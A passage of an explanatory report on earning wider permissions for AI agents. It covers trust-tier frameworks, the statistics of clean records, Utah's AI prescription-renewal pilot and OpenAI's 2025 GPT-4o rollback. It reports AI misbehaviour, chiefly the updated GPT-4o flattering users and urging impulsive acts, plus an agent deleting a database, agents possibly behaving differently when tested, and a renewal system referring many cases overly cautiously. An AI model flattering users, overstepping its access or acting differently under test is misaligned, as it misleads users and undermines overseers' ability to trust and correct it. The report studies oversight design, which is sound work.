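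Users learn something about an agent by working with it, especially if they check the results. But hundreds of successful edits are weak evidence of how the agent would handle a deployment. Users who click "approve" also rarely learn which requests were dangerous, much like the advanced care paramedics who practise for years without expert feedback.

A company could instead decide how much checking each permission needs before anyone turns it on. Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, interviewed 18 senior practitioners in fields such as banking, defence and aviation. They propose that an agent's authority should match the testing, containment and human oversight around it, and that more authority is not inherently better. The interviews support this as a reasonable hypothesis, but the researchers leave testing it to later studies. In the shop, the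 agent could freely edit code that the tests cover well, while a person would approve each deployment.

Ontario's patches suggest how to make that approval meaningful, because a narrow patch point gives the physician a specific decision to make. A physician who had to approve every intravenous line might well start approving them automatically. This report has no figures on how often base hospital physicians refuse a request or miss a mistake, so the main evidence for the comparison is the testers' falling refusal rate.

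Someone who receives three requests in 10,000 actions may read each one carefully, but they will know less about what the agent has been doing than if it asked more often. A paramedic who patches to a physician can describe the patient and answer the physician's questions. A request to deploy the tax fix should likewise include the changed code, the test results and a way to undo the deployment, so that the person approving it can judge whether to go ahead.

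## Proposals for agents that earn wider permissions

Some researchers and companies have proposed that AI agents earn wider permissions through their record at work. An agent would start in a narrow permission tier, move up after a period of good results and move down quickly after bad ones. Ontario treats paramedics somewhat similarly, with consolidation for new ones and deactivation for those who make serious mistakes. Three of these proposals set out detailed rules, but none comes with evidence that promoted agents cause less harm than agents given the same permissions from the start.

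*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) grades each of an agent's skills separately. *The Agentic Trust Framework* (2026) promotes the whole agent through four levels named after jobs. It comes from the Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance for businesses. *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*, from Amazon's cloud computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), gives the whole agent a score out of 100.

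| | Digital Apprentice | Agentic Trust Framework | AWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| What moves between tiers | One skill | The whole agent | The whole agent |
| Evidence for promotion | Few corrections, and fewer than before | Minimum time, accuracy, security tests, business value, no critical incidents | A score that stays high over 50 actions |
| Who signs | A person | Technical and business owners, joined at higher levels by the security team and a risk committee | Nobody named |
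| What triggers demotion | Too many corrections, or unfamiliar inputs | Any significant incident | A low overall or safety score, or a detected attack |
| Published test | A small pilot of output quality | One unnamed team's experience | None |

### How one skill gains and loses autonomy

In the Digital Apprentice, a skill is one type of work, such as deciding refunds. Each skill starts at Pre-L0, where the agent watches people do the work and produces nothing. After a set number of sessions, a person can authorize L0, where the agent writes drafts in isolation and a supervisor reviews all of them. At L1, the agent's drafts are ready to carry out, but a person must approve each one first. At L2, the agent does the work alone and people step in only for exceptions. The move from L1 to L2 matters most because people no longer review every output after it.

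The main measure is the correction rate. Weber and Taneja divide a skill's outputs into evaluation windows of equal size and calculate, for each window:

correction rate = outputs that needed a human correction ÷ all outputs in the window

A skill moves up from L0 or L1 only if it meets these conditions:

- The correction rate is lower than it was three windows earlier.
- The rate is no higher than a fixed limit.
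- If the organization has a validated way to score quality, a required share of the window's outputs reaches the minimum score.
- A person authorizes the promotion, and the system records who did.

Demotion needs no authorization. The system moves a skill down when its correction rate exceeds a second, higher limit, or when the inputs look too different from those the agent has handled before. To move back up, the skill has to meet all the conditions again, including a new authorization.

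Weber and Taneja don't specify the window size or the limits. Suppose an online shop uses windows of 50 refund decisions and has no validated quality score. It promotes a skill from L1 to L2 when the rate is 4% or below, and demotes it from L2 when the rate is above 10%. The refund skill has already reached L1.

| Window | Tier | Corrections | Rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | L1 | 9 | 18% | No earlier window to compare |
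| 2 | L1 | 6 | 12% | No comparison yet |
| 3 | L1 | 5 | 10% | No comparison yet |
| 4 | L1 | 3 | 6% | Better than window 1, but above 4% |
| 5 | L1 | 2 | 4% | Better than window 2 and within the limit, so the manager authorizes L2 |
| 6 | L2 | 1 | 2% | Stays at L2 |
| 7 | L2 | 6 | 12% | Above 10%, so the skill returns to L1 |

By the end of window 5, staff have reviewed 250 refund decisions. In window 7, the shop begins selling gift cards, and the agent sends several refunds to the wrong place. Staff correct these refunds only after they have gone out. The check for unfamiliar inputs might have caught the change sooner. The agent's other skills, such as answering questions about delivery, keep their tiers.

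Corrections may jump because the agent got worse, but Weber and Taneja also consider that the person's methods or the standard for judging the work may have changed. If the manager had tightened the refund policy in window 7, the agent would need the new policy. Demoting it until then would still be sensible, because it would be making decisions the shop no longer wanted.

The improvement condition seems poorly designed. If the agent had needed no corrections in window 2, it could not have qualified in window 5, because no rate is lower than zero. An agent with a steady underlying rate of 4% would show an improvement in about two checks out of five by luck. The fixed limit provides most of the test's value, and the shop could probably drop the improvement condition.

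A low correction rate can also mean that the reviewer has stopped checking carefully. Weber and Taneja acknowledge this and recommend planting occasional errors to see whether reviewers catch them. The problem gets worse at L2. If staff examined only 10 of the 50 decisions in window 6 and corrected one, the recorded rate would be 2%, but nobody would know how many of the other 40 were wrong. Reviewing a random sample and calculating the rate from that sample alone would fix this.

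In the pilot, Weber and Taneja, who work for the company Pheo, tested whether organizing a professional's methods into reference material improved an AI model's answers. The model answered 40 to 60 prompts per condition, and another model graded the answers from 0 to 1 on six qualities. Organizing the methods raised the average from 0.717 to 0.957. When the topics changed, the average fell to 0.930, and a method that combined several candidate answers restored it to 0.957. Weber and Taneja did not promote or demote any skill in the pilot, so it is not evidence for the tier rules.

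### Promoting the whole agent

An Intern agent in the Agentic Trust Framework can only read data and report on it. A Junior agent proposes actions and carries them out once a person approves. A Senior agent acts within set limits, for example when handling customer refunds, and tells people afterwards. A Principal agent runs its own area of work and refers only unusual cases to people.

An agent must spend at least two weeks as an Intern, four as a Junior agent and eight as a Senior agent. People must accept more than 95% of its recommendations before it becomes Senior, and it needs accuracy above 99% to become Principal. Each promotion also requires no critical incidents and evidence that the agent is useful to the business. Security checks become more demanding at each level. For example, a Senior agent must undergo a simulated break-in.

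The acceptance rate is a weak measure of accuracy. Claude Code's users approve about 97% of its permission requests, which would satisfy the rule for a Senior agent, but the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. Minimum times are also a weak test unless the agent is used often. An agent that made only 20 recommendations in four weeks could meet both requirements if staff accepted them all.

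The framework's one example is an unnamed healthcare IT team that had a near miss with an automated system that had too many permissions. Its new agent spent two weeks as an Intern and then became Junior. Staff approved more than 95% of its recommendations without changes. The account ends before the agent took any action without approval, so it provides no evidence about the riskier promotions.

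Others have since built software to apply the framework. *Every RSAC Keynote Asked the Same Five Questions* (Woodruff, 2026) describes a toolkit from a team at Microsoft that made over 7,000 governance decisions for 11 agents in 11 days. This shows the software can keep up with busy agents. But 11 days is shorter than the minimum time an agent must spend as an Intern, so the trial could not have tested promotion on the framework's schedule. Woodruff wrote the framework and runs a company that helps organizations adopt it.

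Yami's *Implementing the Agentic Trust Framework* describes another implementation, built because the framework came only as documentation, with no way to test it on real agents. Yami's sample code requires 90% accuracy, below the framework's 95%, so an agent could qualify for promotion under one implementation and not under another. The framework is still developing. Its maturity levels also appear in the Cloud Security Alliance's *Operationalizing the Agentic Control Plane* (2026), which was released for open peer review in June.

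AWS uses a finer scale. Its software scores an agent's last 50 actions on accuracy (25% of the total), safety, consistency and compliance (20% each), and efficiency (15%). The total determines the tier:

| Tier | Score | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | 0–40 | Read and list |
| T2 | 41–70 | Also write, with human approval for high-risk actions |
| T3 | 71–90 | Execute and modify, with people reviewing anomalies |
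| T4 | 91–100 | Everything, with people checking only afterwards |

To enter a tier, an agent must keep its score at least five points above the bottom of the tier's range for the whole window, and it drops out if its score falls to the bottom. For T4, the score must stay at 96 or above to enter, and the agent falls back at 91. This gap stops agents from switching constantly between tiers.

Because an average can hide a serious weakness, AWS sets a separate minimum for safety and immediately demotes any agent that scores below it. Without that minimum, an agent with 50 for safety and 100 for everything else would score 90 overall, enough to remain in T3. If staff reject 30% of the actions an agent proposes, its safety score cannot exceed 70. AWS also adds artificial cases to the agent's normal work and checks whether it uses the right tools in the right order.

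AWS enforces the tiers in a separate program that checks each tool call, so a demoted agent cannot keep a permission by ignoring an instruction. The weakness is that an agent at T1 can only read and list, so its score earns it its first permission to write before it has written anything. Human approval of high-risk actions at T2 reduces the danger, but grading each skill separately would be better, because a score for reading and listing is little evidence about writing, just as an ACP's ten patients a year are little evidence about intubation.

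### Fast demotion can miss a slow decline

All three schemes make promotion slower than demotion. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams of people and AI, does this explicitly. It recommends three work cycles before the first promotion, five before the second and eight before the third, but lets any team member demote an AI system without formal approval. This is reasonable because a mistaken demotion mostly wastes staff time, whereas a delay in demoting a faulty agent could harm customers.

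However, the trigger for demotion must be chosen carefully. In *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026) simulated a rule that lowers an agent's authority when its readiness score, which cannot exceed 0.8, falls by more than 0.10 in one time step. To gain a level, the agent's score must stay clearly above its current range for three consecutive steps. They compared this with a rule that requires three consecutive steps for both promotion and demotion.

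When the agent's condition worsened suddenly, the fast rule reacted in the same step and the slower rule reacted two steps later. When the same decline took 5 to 20 steps, the fast rule left the agent with too much authority for about 16 to 19 of the period's 20 steps, compared with about 10 for the slower rule. A score that falls by 0.09 at every step never triggers the fast rule, however low it gets. AWS and the Digital Apprentice avoid this flaw because they compare results with a fixed limit. The study used 100 simulated runs and no real agents, but the flaw follows directly from the rule.

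A demotion also has to apply to actions already under way. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) gives the example of a trading agent whose approved order is waiting in a queue when the agent's trading limit falls. If the program that submits the order treats it as already approved, the order goes through under the old limit. Shajari proposes numbering each version of the agent's authority and checking the number again just before the action takes effect. A shop could run the same check on refunds that the agent approved before its demotion but the bank has not yet paid.

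### What a clean record proves

If an agent fails each task independently with unknown probability *p*, the probability that it completes *n* tasks without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this probability is 5%. Any higher failure rate would make a run without failures even less likely.

Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the upper bound is about 3/*n*. The approximation is slightly too high for small *n*, so the first two rows below use the exact formula.

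| Tasks without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

An agent with 300 clean runs may have an error rate well below the 1% bound. The record is also good evidence that the agent has no common faults, since an agent that got 5% of refunds wrong would have almost no chance of completing 300 without an error.

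A clean record over a few hundred tasks is weak evidence about the risk of rare disasters. Suppose an agent deletes a shop's customer database once in every 10,000 tasks on average. It has a 97% chance of completing 300 tasks without doing so. If the shop then gives it 10,000 tasks a year, the chance of losing the database that year is about 63%. *Assured autonomy* (2025) argues that the usual objectives for generative AI add to this problem because they reward performance in typical cases and smooth over the rare ones that careful planning should consider.

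The 3/*n* bound also assumes that the number of trials was fixed beforehand. Promotion often depends instead on an unbroken run of successes, however many trials that takes. Under one software project's design document, *trust model*, an agent moves up a tier for a class of task after 20 successful runs in a row. If a failure only restarts the count, an agent that fails one task in ten will reach 20 in a row after about 72 tasks on average. The project adds a 30-day wait after some failures, which delays such an agent but still lets it try again. A rule that counts all failures over a longer period would be harder to pass by luck.

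A long record can also make a manager overconfident about unfamiliar requests. If 3 of the 300 refunds involved gift cards, the agent has only three clean results for gift cards, and the upper bound for those is 63%. If none did, the record provides no evidence about how the agent handles them.

The bound applies only to failures that somebody notices. In *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, Loke, Price and Herxheimer (2007) point out that drug studies find more side effects when researchers look for them carefully, and that trials often exclude the patients most likely to be harmed. Reviewers will likewise underestimate an agent's failure rate if they skim its work or give it only easy requests. In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. If the shop's reviewers caught errors at that rate, 300 refunds with no errors found would leave a bound of about 7%.

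Counting single tasks can also understate what an agent could do over many attempts. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies tests of whether an agent could complete a dangerous task. In these tests, a clean record means that the agent failed every stage. An agent with a 10% chance of passing each stage of a four-stage task has about a 1% chance of finishing within 100 attempts if every failure sends it back to the start. If it keeps its progress, the chance is about 99%.

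Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate that if an agent fails ten tests at each of a task's four stages, and each failure erases all progress, we can be 97.5% confident that its chance of completing the task over 169 attempts is at most 1%. If the agent keeps its progress, the same 40 tests support that limit for only 10 attempts, so an agent that saves notes and files between attempts needs many more tests. Both results assume that the agent is no more likely to succeed in real use than in the tests, which may be false if it behaves differently when tested.

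### Why a paramedic's consolidation can be short

A new PCP in Ontario can finish consolidation in three shifts. If the PCP treated 20 patients in that time without a mistake, the record alone would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%. A medical director would hardly accept that without other evidence.

But the PCP has already completed a long course, practised in clinical and field placements, and passed the medical director's evaluation. Medical directors have also seen many earlier graduates and know roughly which mistakes to expect. People who understand why a treatment is dangerous can usually apply that reason to a new patient, and they often notice when a case is beyond them. Consolidation mainly checks that the PCP can apply their training on the job.

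This reasoning can fail for people too, as it did with the experienced ACPs who left breathing tubes in the gullet, and it is weaker still for agents. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) found that newer models were noticeably safer and better at judging their own confidence, but little more consistent. An agent can therefore do well on average and still handle the same request differently another day. Shajari adds that organizations cannot assume an agent will recognize exceptional circumstances and hold back, as a trusted employee might.

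An agent therefore needs a longer record than a paramedic to justify the same confidence, but it can build one faster. A busy shop's agent might handle 300 refunds in a day, and the shop could test it on hundreds of artificial gift-card requests before letting it handle a real one. Nobody could arrange for a new PCP to treat hundreds of patients with a rare condition.

### Should permission follow the record or the risk?

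The best argument for earned tiers is that the usual alternatives are worse. AWS observes that most teams give an agent either full access, which is risky, or read-only access, which wastes much of what it could do. A trial period lets a company find common faults while people still check the work. It also shows how the agent performs with the company's own customers and systems, which a developer's general tests may not cover.

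The rival view is that permission should depend on how much harm an action could do and whether anyone can undo it. Zheng and colleagues at ExxonMobil take this approach when they restrict agents to less than the agents can do. They would treat an agent that saves code changes to a repository differently from one that sends commands to a chemical plant, because people can restore the old code but may be unable to reverse the chemical process, however good either agent's record is.

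A rough calculation supports the second view for serious harms. Suppose a wrong refund costs the shop $40 and losing its customer database would cost $5 million. After 300 clean runs at each task, the 1% bound puts the expected loss at up to 40 cents per refund, which the shop might accept, but up to $50,000 per database task. The agent would need about 37 million clean runs to bring the database figure down to 40 cents.

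Suppose the shop adds a tested backup, so that a deletion costs only $500 in staff time. The agent would then need 3,750 clean runs to reach the same expected loss. The backup reduces expected loss far more than any record the agent could realistically build. AWS records the state before each action to make recovery possible, but at T4 an agent has full access and people check only afterwards. No score based on 50 actions justifies that arrangement for an action that nobody can undo.

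Setting permissions by risk alone is not enough either. It would give a careful agent and a careless one the same permission to issue refunds, and it provides no reason to demote an agent whose work is getting worse. Requiring approval forever can also cause approval fatigue. Zheng and colleagues say an organization could move a system from giving advice to acting under supervision as the organization gets better at reversing mistakes and its staff gain confidence.

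The two approaches work well together if risk sets the maximum permissions and the agent's record determines how much of that maximum it receives. The *trust model* document does this by requiring a person to approve every task in its riskiest tier, regardless of the agent's history. In Shajari's design, the person or organization responsible for an agent sets a ceiling on its authority, and evidence can raise or lower its permissions only below that ceiling. The evidence counts only while conditions resemble those in which it was collected, so a trading agent tested in calm markets could lose authority in a crash without having changed or made a mistake. Shajari has tested the design only in simulated trading.

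The shop manager could let the agent issue refunds of up to $20 at first and raise the limit to $200 as it builds a good record, but always require approval for deleting customer records. Ontario sets a similar ceiling for paramedics. A medical director cannot authorize a PCP to run a ventilator, however good the PCP's record is. A ceiling on an agent's permissions is useful only if it covers everything the agent's tools can reach, as the Replit deletion showed.

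## Utah: an AI system that renews prescriptions

In January 2026, Utah announced a pilot in which an AI agent made by the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for common drugs. The agent questions the patient, looks up records and can send a renewal to a pharmacy. Physicians approve every renewal at first. If the results are good enough, they will check renewals only after the agent has issued them, and eventually check only a sample. Seven months after the launch, physicians were still approving every renewal.

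### A waiver instead of a licence

Utah allowed the system to operate under a temporary waiver of particular rules, not a licence. The Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, can grant a company such a waiver so that the state can test its product. The office cannot do this alone, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. For Doctronic, it needed the agreement of the Division of Professional Licensing, which can act against people who practise medicine without a licence. Earlier waivers covered a mental health app for teenagers and a tool that helps diagnose dental conditions, according to JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process as States Test AI Governance*.

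The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which is the signed version despite its title. The division promises not to take action over unlicensed practice as long as the system only renews prescriptions and Doctronic keeps to the agreement. The waiver runs for 12 months from October 24, 2025, when the last party signed. Doctronic may request one extension of up to 12 months, so any prescription renewals after late October 2026 depend on that extension. The office can end the agreement at any time, for any reason.

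A state can waive only its own rules. Federal law does not allow AI programs to handle prescriptions either, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has signalled that it does not plan to intervene. The pilot therefore depends partly on inaction by the FDA, which did not sign the agreement.

### From the request to the pharmacy

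Suppose a patient has no refills left for a blood pressure drug. The patient proves their identity online and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The system compares the prescription with records from Surescripts, a network that shows which drugs pharmacies have dispensed. The patient then answers questions about whether the drug is working, side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent illness. If the system determines that a renewal is appropriate, it can authorize a 30-, 60- or 90-day supply. It may not start a new drug or change a dose. The patient pays $4, according to *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a summary by the law firm Dinsmore.

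A physician takes over in any of these situations:

- The patient asks for one, at any point.
- The pharmacist, who can see that the renewal came from an AI system, has a concern.
- The records show a more recent prescription, for instance at a different dose.
- The patient's information conflicts or suggests a complication, or the case is too complex.

The last trigger is the weakest because the agreement mentions "predetermined safety thresholds" for complexity without giving any, and the system itself has to detect when a case exceeds them.

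The agreement lists 192 drugs, including vitamin E, antidepressants, birth control and apixaban, which prevents blood clots. The list leaves out controlled substances, injected drugs, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026).

The exclusion for laboratory monitoring does not cover every drug for which test results can matter. The list includes metformin, a diabetes drug, and several statins, which lower cholesterol, even though the same memorandum points out that blood test results can matter when renewing these drugs. This weakens the office's argument that requiring access to patients' full health records would add little safety because the drugs that most need them are already excluded.

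### How physician review shrinks

A physician licensed in Utah must review every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, the system issues the renewal and a physician reviews it afterwards. From then on, physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month. Each quarter, they also analyze the cases that the system referred to a physician.

If the system made no serious errors with the first 250 patients, the 95% upper bound on its rate of serious errors would be about 1.2%. If it made none with all 1,250, the bound would be about 0.24%, provided that the reviewers noticed every error. After that, sampling adds little protection against rare errors. Suppose one renewal in 1,000 is dangerous and the system issues 10,000 a year. Physicians who sample 10% of them have about a 35% chance of seeing none of the ten dangerous renewals. If they sample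 5%, the chance is about 60%.

The agreement lists the measures for judging each stage, such as how often physicians agree with the system, but does not set a required figure for any of them. Two later Utah pilots do set required figures. One, described in PYMNTS's *Legion Health AI Cleared to Provide Faster Refills for Utah Patients*, is for stable psychiatric patients. The other, covered in ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), lets an AI system from Nolla Health write first prescriptions for acne.

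| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Renew common drugs | Renew psychiatric patients' drugs | Start acne treatment |
| Physician approves beforehand | First 250 patients | First 250 renewals | First 100 patients, with two physicians each |
| Physician reviews every case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 renewals | Up to 500 patients |
| Later checks | 5–10% a month | Random monthly checks | 10% a month, and every case with a side effect or referral |
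| Target for moving on | No figure | Over 98% agreement, then over 99% | 95% agreement, no serious adverse events, written state approval |

Numerical criteria make it harder to promote a system without justification, but a system can still pass by luck when the sample is small. A system with a true agreement rate of 97% would have about a one in eight chance of passing Legion's first test. By October 2026, a fourth company, August AI, also had a pilot, and two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on to the state's experiment, according to *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026).

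### Early results

In May 2026, the state published results from the pilot's first five months. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases.

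The 97% figure is biased in the system's favor. The second physician reviewed only the cases where the first had doubts, so this review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. Nobody rechecked the other 91% for something the first physician had missed. A rate of 97% would meet Nolla's target but 91% would not, and neither would meet Legion's, although the companies may define agreement differently.

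The system referred the remaining 28% of cases to a physician. The physicians considered 31% of the clinical referrals overly cautious. It is better to refer too many cases than too few, at least while a physician is available to take them.

These figures come from Doctronic's own physicians and a small sample. The company's better-known claim, that its system matches clinicians 99.2% of the time, refers to treatment plans in a study of 500 urgent-care appointments, which Doctronic described in its proposal to the state. The leading diagnosis matched in 81% of cases, and the study did not measure renewals.

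After about three months, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated the disagreements between its system and physicians as moderate risk at worst. An outside team that tried to make the system misbehave found possible weaknesses, but the office judged that ordinary users were unlikely to be harmed. The office said it had no robust evidence of benefit yet, because it had planned to measure most benefits in later stages.

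### Liability and insurance

A patient harmed by the system can still sue, because the agreement waives none of the patient's legal remedies. The agreement also makes Doctronic responsible for claims against the two state bodies. But the division promises not to discipline a clinician whose only role is to be the named prescriber on the system's renewals, so such a clinician could be sued but would not lose their licence over it.

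The agreement requires Doctronic to have adequate financial resources but not to carry insurance. According to Fortune (2026), Doctronic says it has a malpractice policy that covers the AI. Michelle Mello, a professor of health law at Stanford, said in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that the courts have not yet decided whether a company in this position bears the responsibility a prescribing doctor normally would.

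Doctronic tried to settle that question in its favour through its terms of service. They stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", denied that any doctor–patient relationship existed, and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. For someone paying $4 per renewal, the cap would almost always be $200. A malpractice policy is worth little to patients who have already signed away their claims by accepting such terms. In May 2026 the state's AI office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for claims about renewals. It reasoned that Doctronic was in effect exercising clinical judgment and should face the resulting liability.

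### The medical board's objection

On April 20, 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the pilot's immediate suspension. Its members said they learned of the agreement only after the system went live. They argued that every refill is a chance to reassess the dose, check for side effects and decide whether the drug still works, and that without this review, patients may stay on outdated treatment for years.

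The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that several medical professionals had vetted the pilot, that a physician was reviewing every decision, and that the board's role was advisory. Physician review is a good reason not to suspend the current stage, but it isn't evidence that the system will be safe when physicians review one renewal in ten.

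Other medical bodies focused on that later stage. The American College of Physicians objected that agreement rates alone cannot show that the system is safe to work independently. In June, representatives of the Federation of State Medical Boards told the Utah Medical Board that their guidance treats AI as a tool that assists clinicians and does not cover autonomous use, according to the board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026). The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) supported suspension. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-chief executive, responded in News From The States that the company was taking part in the process as designed.

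The state argues that ordinary renewals are less careful than the critics imply. In its May memorandum, the AI office noted that clinicians often approve refills from a queue with little review, and that Utah pharmacists may already give an emergency refill without asking the prescriber. About 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and people who run out of a drug they need can also come to harm. But the office conceded that a pharmacist may know the patient, and that missing records matter most in chronic illness, which Doctronic's system mainly handles. That concession supports the board's position. Ordinary practice is still the right comparison, but nobody has yet measured how the pilot compares with it.

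The criticism changed the pilot. The office proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and adding checks for several others. It also proposed that Doctronic encourage patients to share their health records or book a free video visit, and record why any decline. The state's slides for the board, *Healthcare AI*, list one drug removed, clearer liability terms and the start of an independent evaluation. The office and the board have since formed a working group, and the office has asked the board to help assess about 40 new proposals.

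### What prescribers think

Most American prescribers in one survey opposed what the later stages of the pilot would allow. *The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 136 prescribers recruited through the email lists of several institutions. Three-quarters were physicians, most of the others were nurse practitioners, and 86% already used AI at work.

The researchers asked whether an AI system should prescribe without a clinician's sign-off. For refills of low-risk drugs, 23.5% supported it for patients without complex medical problems and 14% for patients with them. Support was 5% or less for refills of high-risk drugs and for all new prescriptions, including the kind Nolla's system now writes.

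Most respondents would not permit autonomous prescribing unless the system referred cases to a clinician whenever its confidence was low. This works only if its confidence is calibrated, meaning it is right about 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence. If the evidence did not favour one treatment, respondents wanted to see the competing options, but if the system had seen too few similar patients, they tended to want no recommendation, since a busy clinician might simply accept a bad one.

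When the researchers described cases in which a patient was harmed, the respondents held organizations, such as the AI company and the health system, more responsible than individuals. The respondents accepted more responsibility themselves when the system had referred the case to a clinician who then agreed with it.

The sample was small and not random, and clinicians have a professional interest in who may prescribe. The survey measures what they would accept, which may differ from what is safe. Still, the low support for even the easiest refills suggests that Utah will struggle to find physicians willing to vouch for the system once they no longer see each case.

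### Who is the medical director?

The Doctronic agreement resembles a paramedic's medical directive. Both allow an act only under written conditions and require some cases to go to a physician. The agreement also starts with a period of supervised work, similar to a new paramedic's consolidation. However, the directive is much more exact. Ontario's PCP directive for intravenous fluids specifies ages and volumes, whereas Utah's agreement mostly names kinds of problems.

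The office's May proposals for three drugs that prevent blood clots come closer. Before each refill, the system would have to ask about unusual bruising, blood in the urine, recent aspirin use and planned procedures, among other things. Any "yes" would send the case to a physician. If every drug had rules like these, an outsider could test whether the system follows them.

No single person or body in Utah fills the medical director's whole role. The AI office and the licensing division grant the authority, and the office can withdraw it. Doctronic's physicians review the cases, and the medical board gives advice. An Ontario medical director grants and withdraws authority and reviews cases under their own licence, and remains responsible for the delegated act. In Utah, a physician who approves a renewal is presumably responsible for it, but once the system issues renewals alone, no clinician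 has to risk their licence for them.

The reviewers also work for the company that wants the system promoted, whereas an Ontario medical director works for a hospital program separate from the ambulance service. The independent evaluation partly makes up for this. Utah could go further and have Doctronic pay for a state-chosen physician who can pause renewals without asking the company.

### If Doctronic changes the model

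The agreement covers Doctronic's "artificial intelligence technology" without specifying a version. In its proposal, which is part of the agreement, Doctronic promises regular updates to the system's guidelines and safety settings and says it will use clinical outcomes in training. No clause requires physicians to resume approving every renewal after a change. The office must approve amendments to the proposal in writing and may impose extra safeguards, so it could demand a new review. But a new model that follows the same written steps might not count as an amendment.

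Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other chief executive, has already raised the possibility of such a change. He told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals because physicians had found many referrals overly cautious. The tuned system would approve renewals for some patients whom the tested system had sent to a physician. If Doctronic made the change after 200 of the first 250 patients, only the last 50 would have tested the system that moved to the next stage.

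State officials have asked the medical board to consider several long-term ways of regulating clinical AI. One is modelled on a physician's licence, with training that the FDA evaluates, a "digital residency" that the state monitors, and continuing enforcement. The residency would need a rule for which updates require the system to start it again.

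## When the model is updated: a 2025 rollback and the FDA's change plans

Utah approved Doctronic's system without specifying a model version, and permissions for any AI agent can have the same gap. If a company tests an agent and promotes it to a higher permission tier, and a developer then changes the underlying model, the agent keeps its wider permissions even though the evidence for them came from a different version. A new version should usually have to pass the cases the old one handled before it inherits the old one's tier.

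OpenAI's experience in April 2025 shows that an update can pass its tests and still make a model worse. The FDA lets makers of AI medical devices agree in advance on how they will test an update, and parts of its method could work for agents.

### The GPT-4o rollback

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model when 500 million people used the service each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. On April 24, 2025, the company began replacing it with an updated version, finishing the next day. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

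OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models partly by having them write responses, rating those responses with several reward signals, and making highly rated responses more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

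Before the launch, the new version generally did well on tests of its behaviour and of subjects such as maths and coding. OpenAI also ran safety tests, mostly for harm by malicious users, but it had no launch test for sycophancy. A small number of ChatGPT users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though none identified the problem as sycophancy. OpenAI launched on the basis of the favourable results despite the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

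The trial with users was a poor check for this fault. OpenAI had trained the model partly on what users liked, and the trial then measured whether users liked the result, so a model that had learned to flatter people would do well in both.

By Sunday, OpenAI knew something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives with every conversation, to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It promised to let behavioural problems block a launch even when its metrics looked good, to test for sycophancy, and to announce even subtle updates. It had not drawn attention to this update because it expected the effect to be small.

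Most people used GPT-4o for conversation, but a similar change in an agent could cost money. A refund agent that became more inclined to agree with customers might calculate every amount correctly but approve refunds the previous version would have refused.

### Better on average, worse at some tasks

Newer versions of a model usually do better overall, so it is easy to overlook the mistakes they make where older versions were right. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) examined how well successive models judge whether a document is relevant to a search. With one set of instructions, moving from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 lost 6.7% of the older version's correct judgments, while moving back lost 21.8% of the newer version's. These figures imply that for every 1,000 judgments Llama 3 got right, Llama 3.1 got about 1,193 right. But it got 67 of the original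 1,000 wrong, and anyone who depended on those would have been better off without the update.

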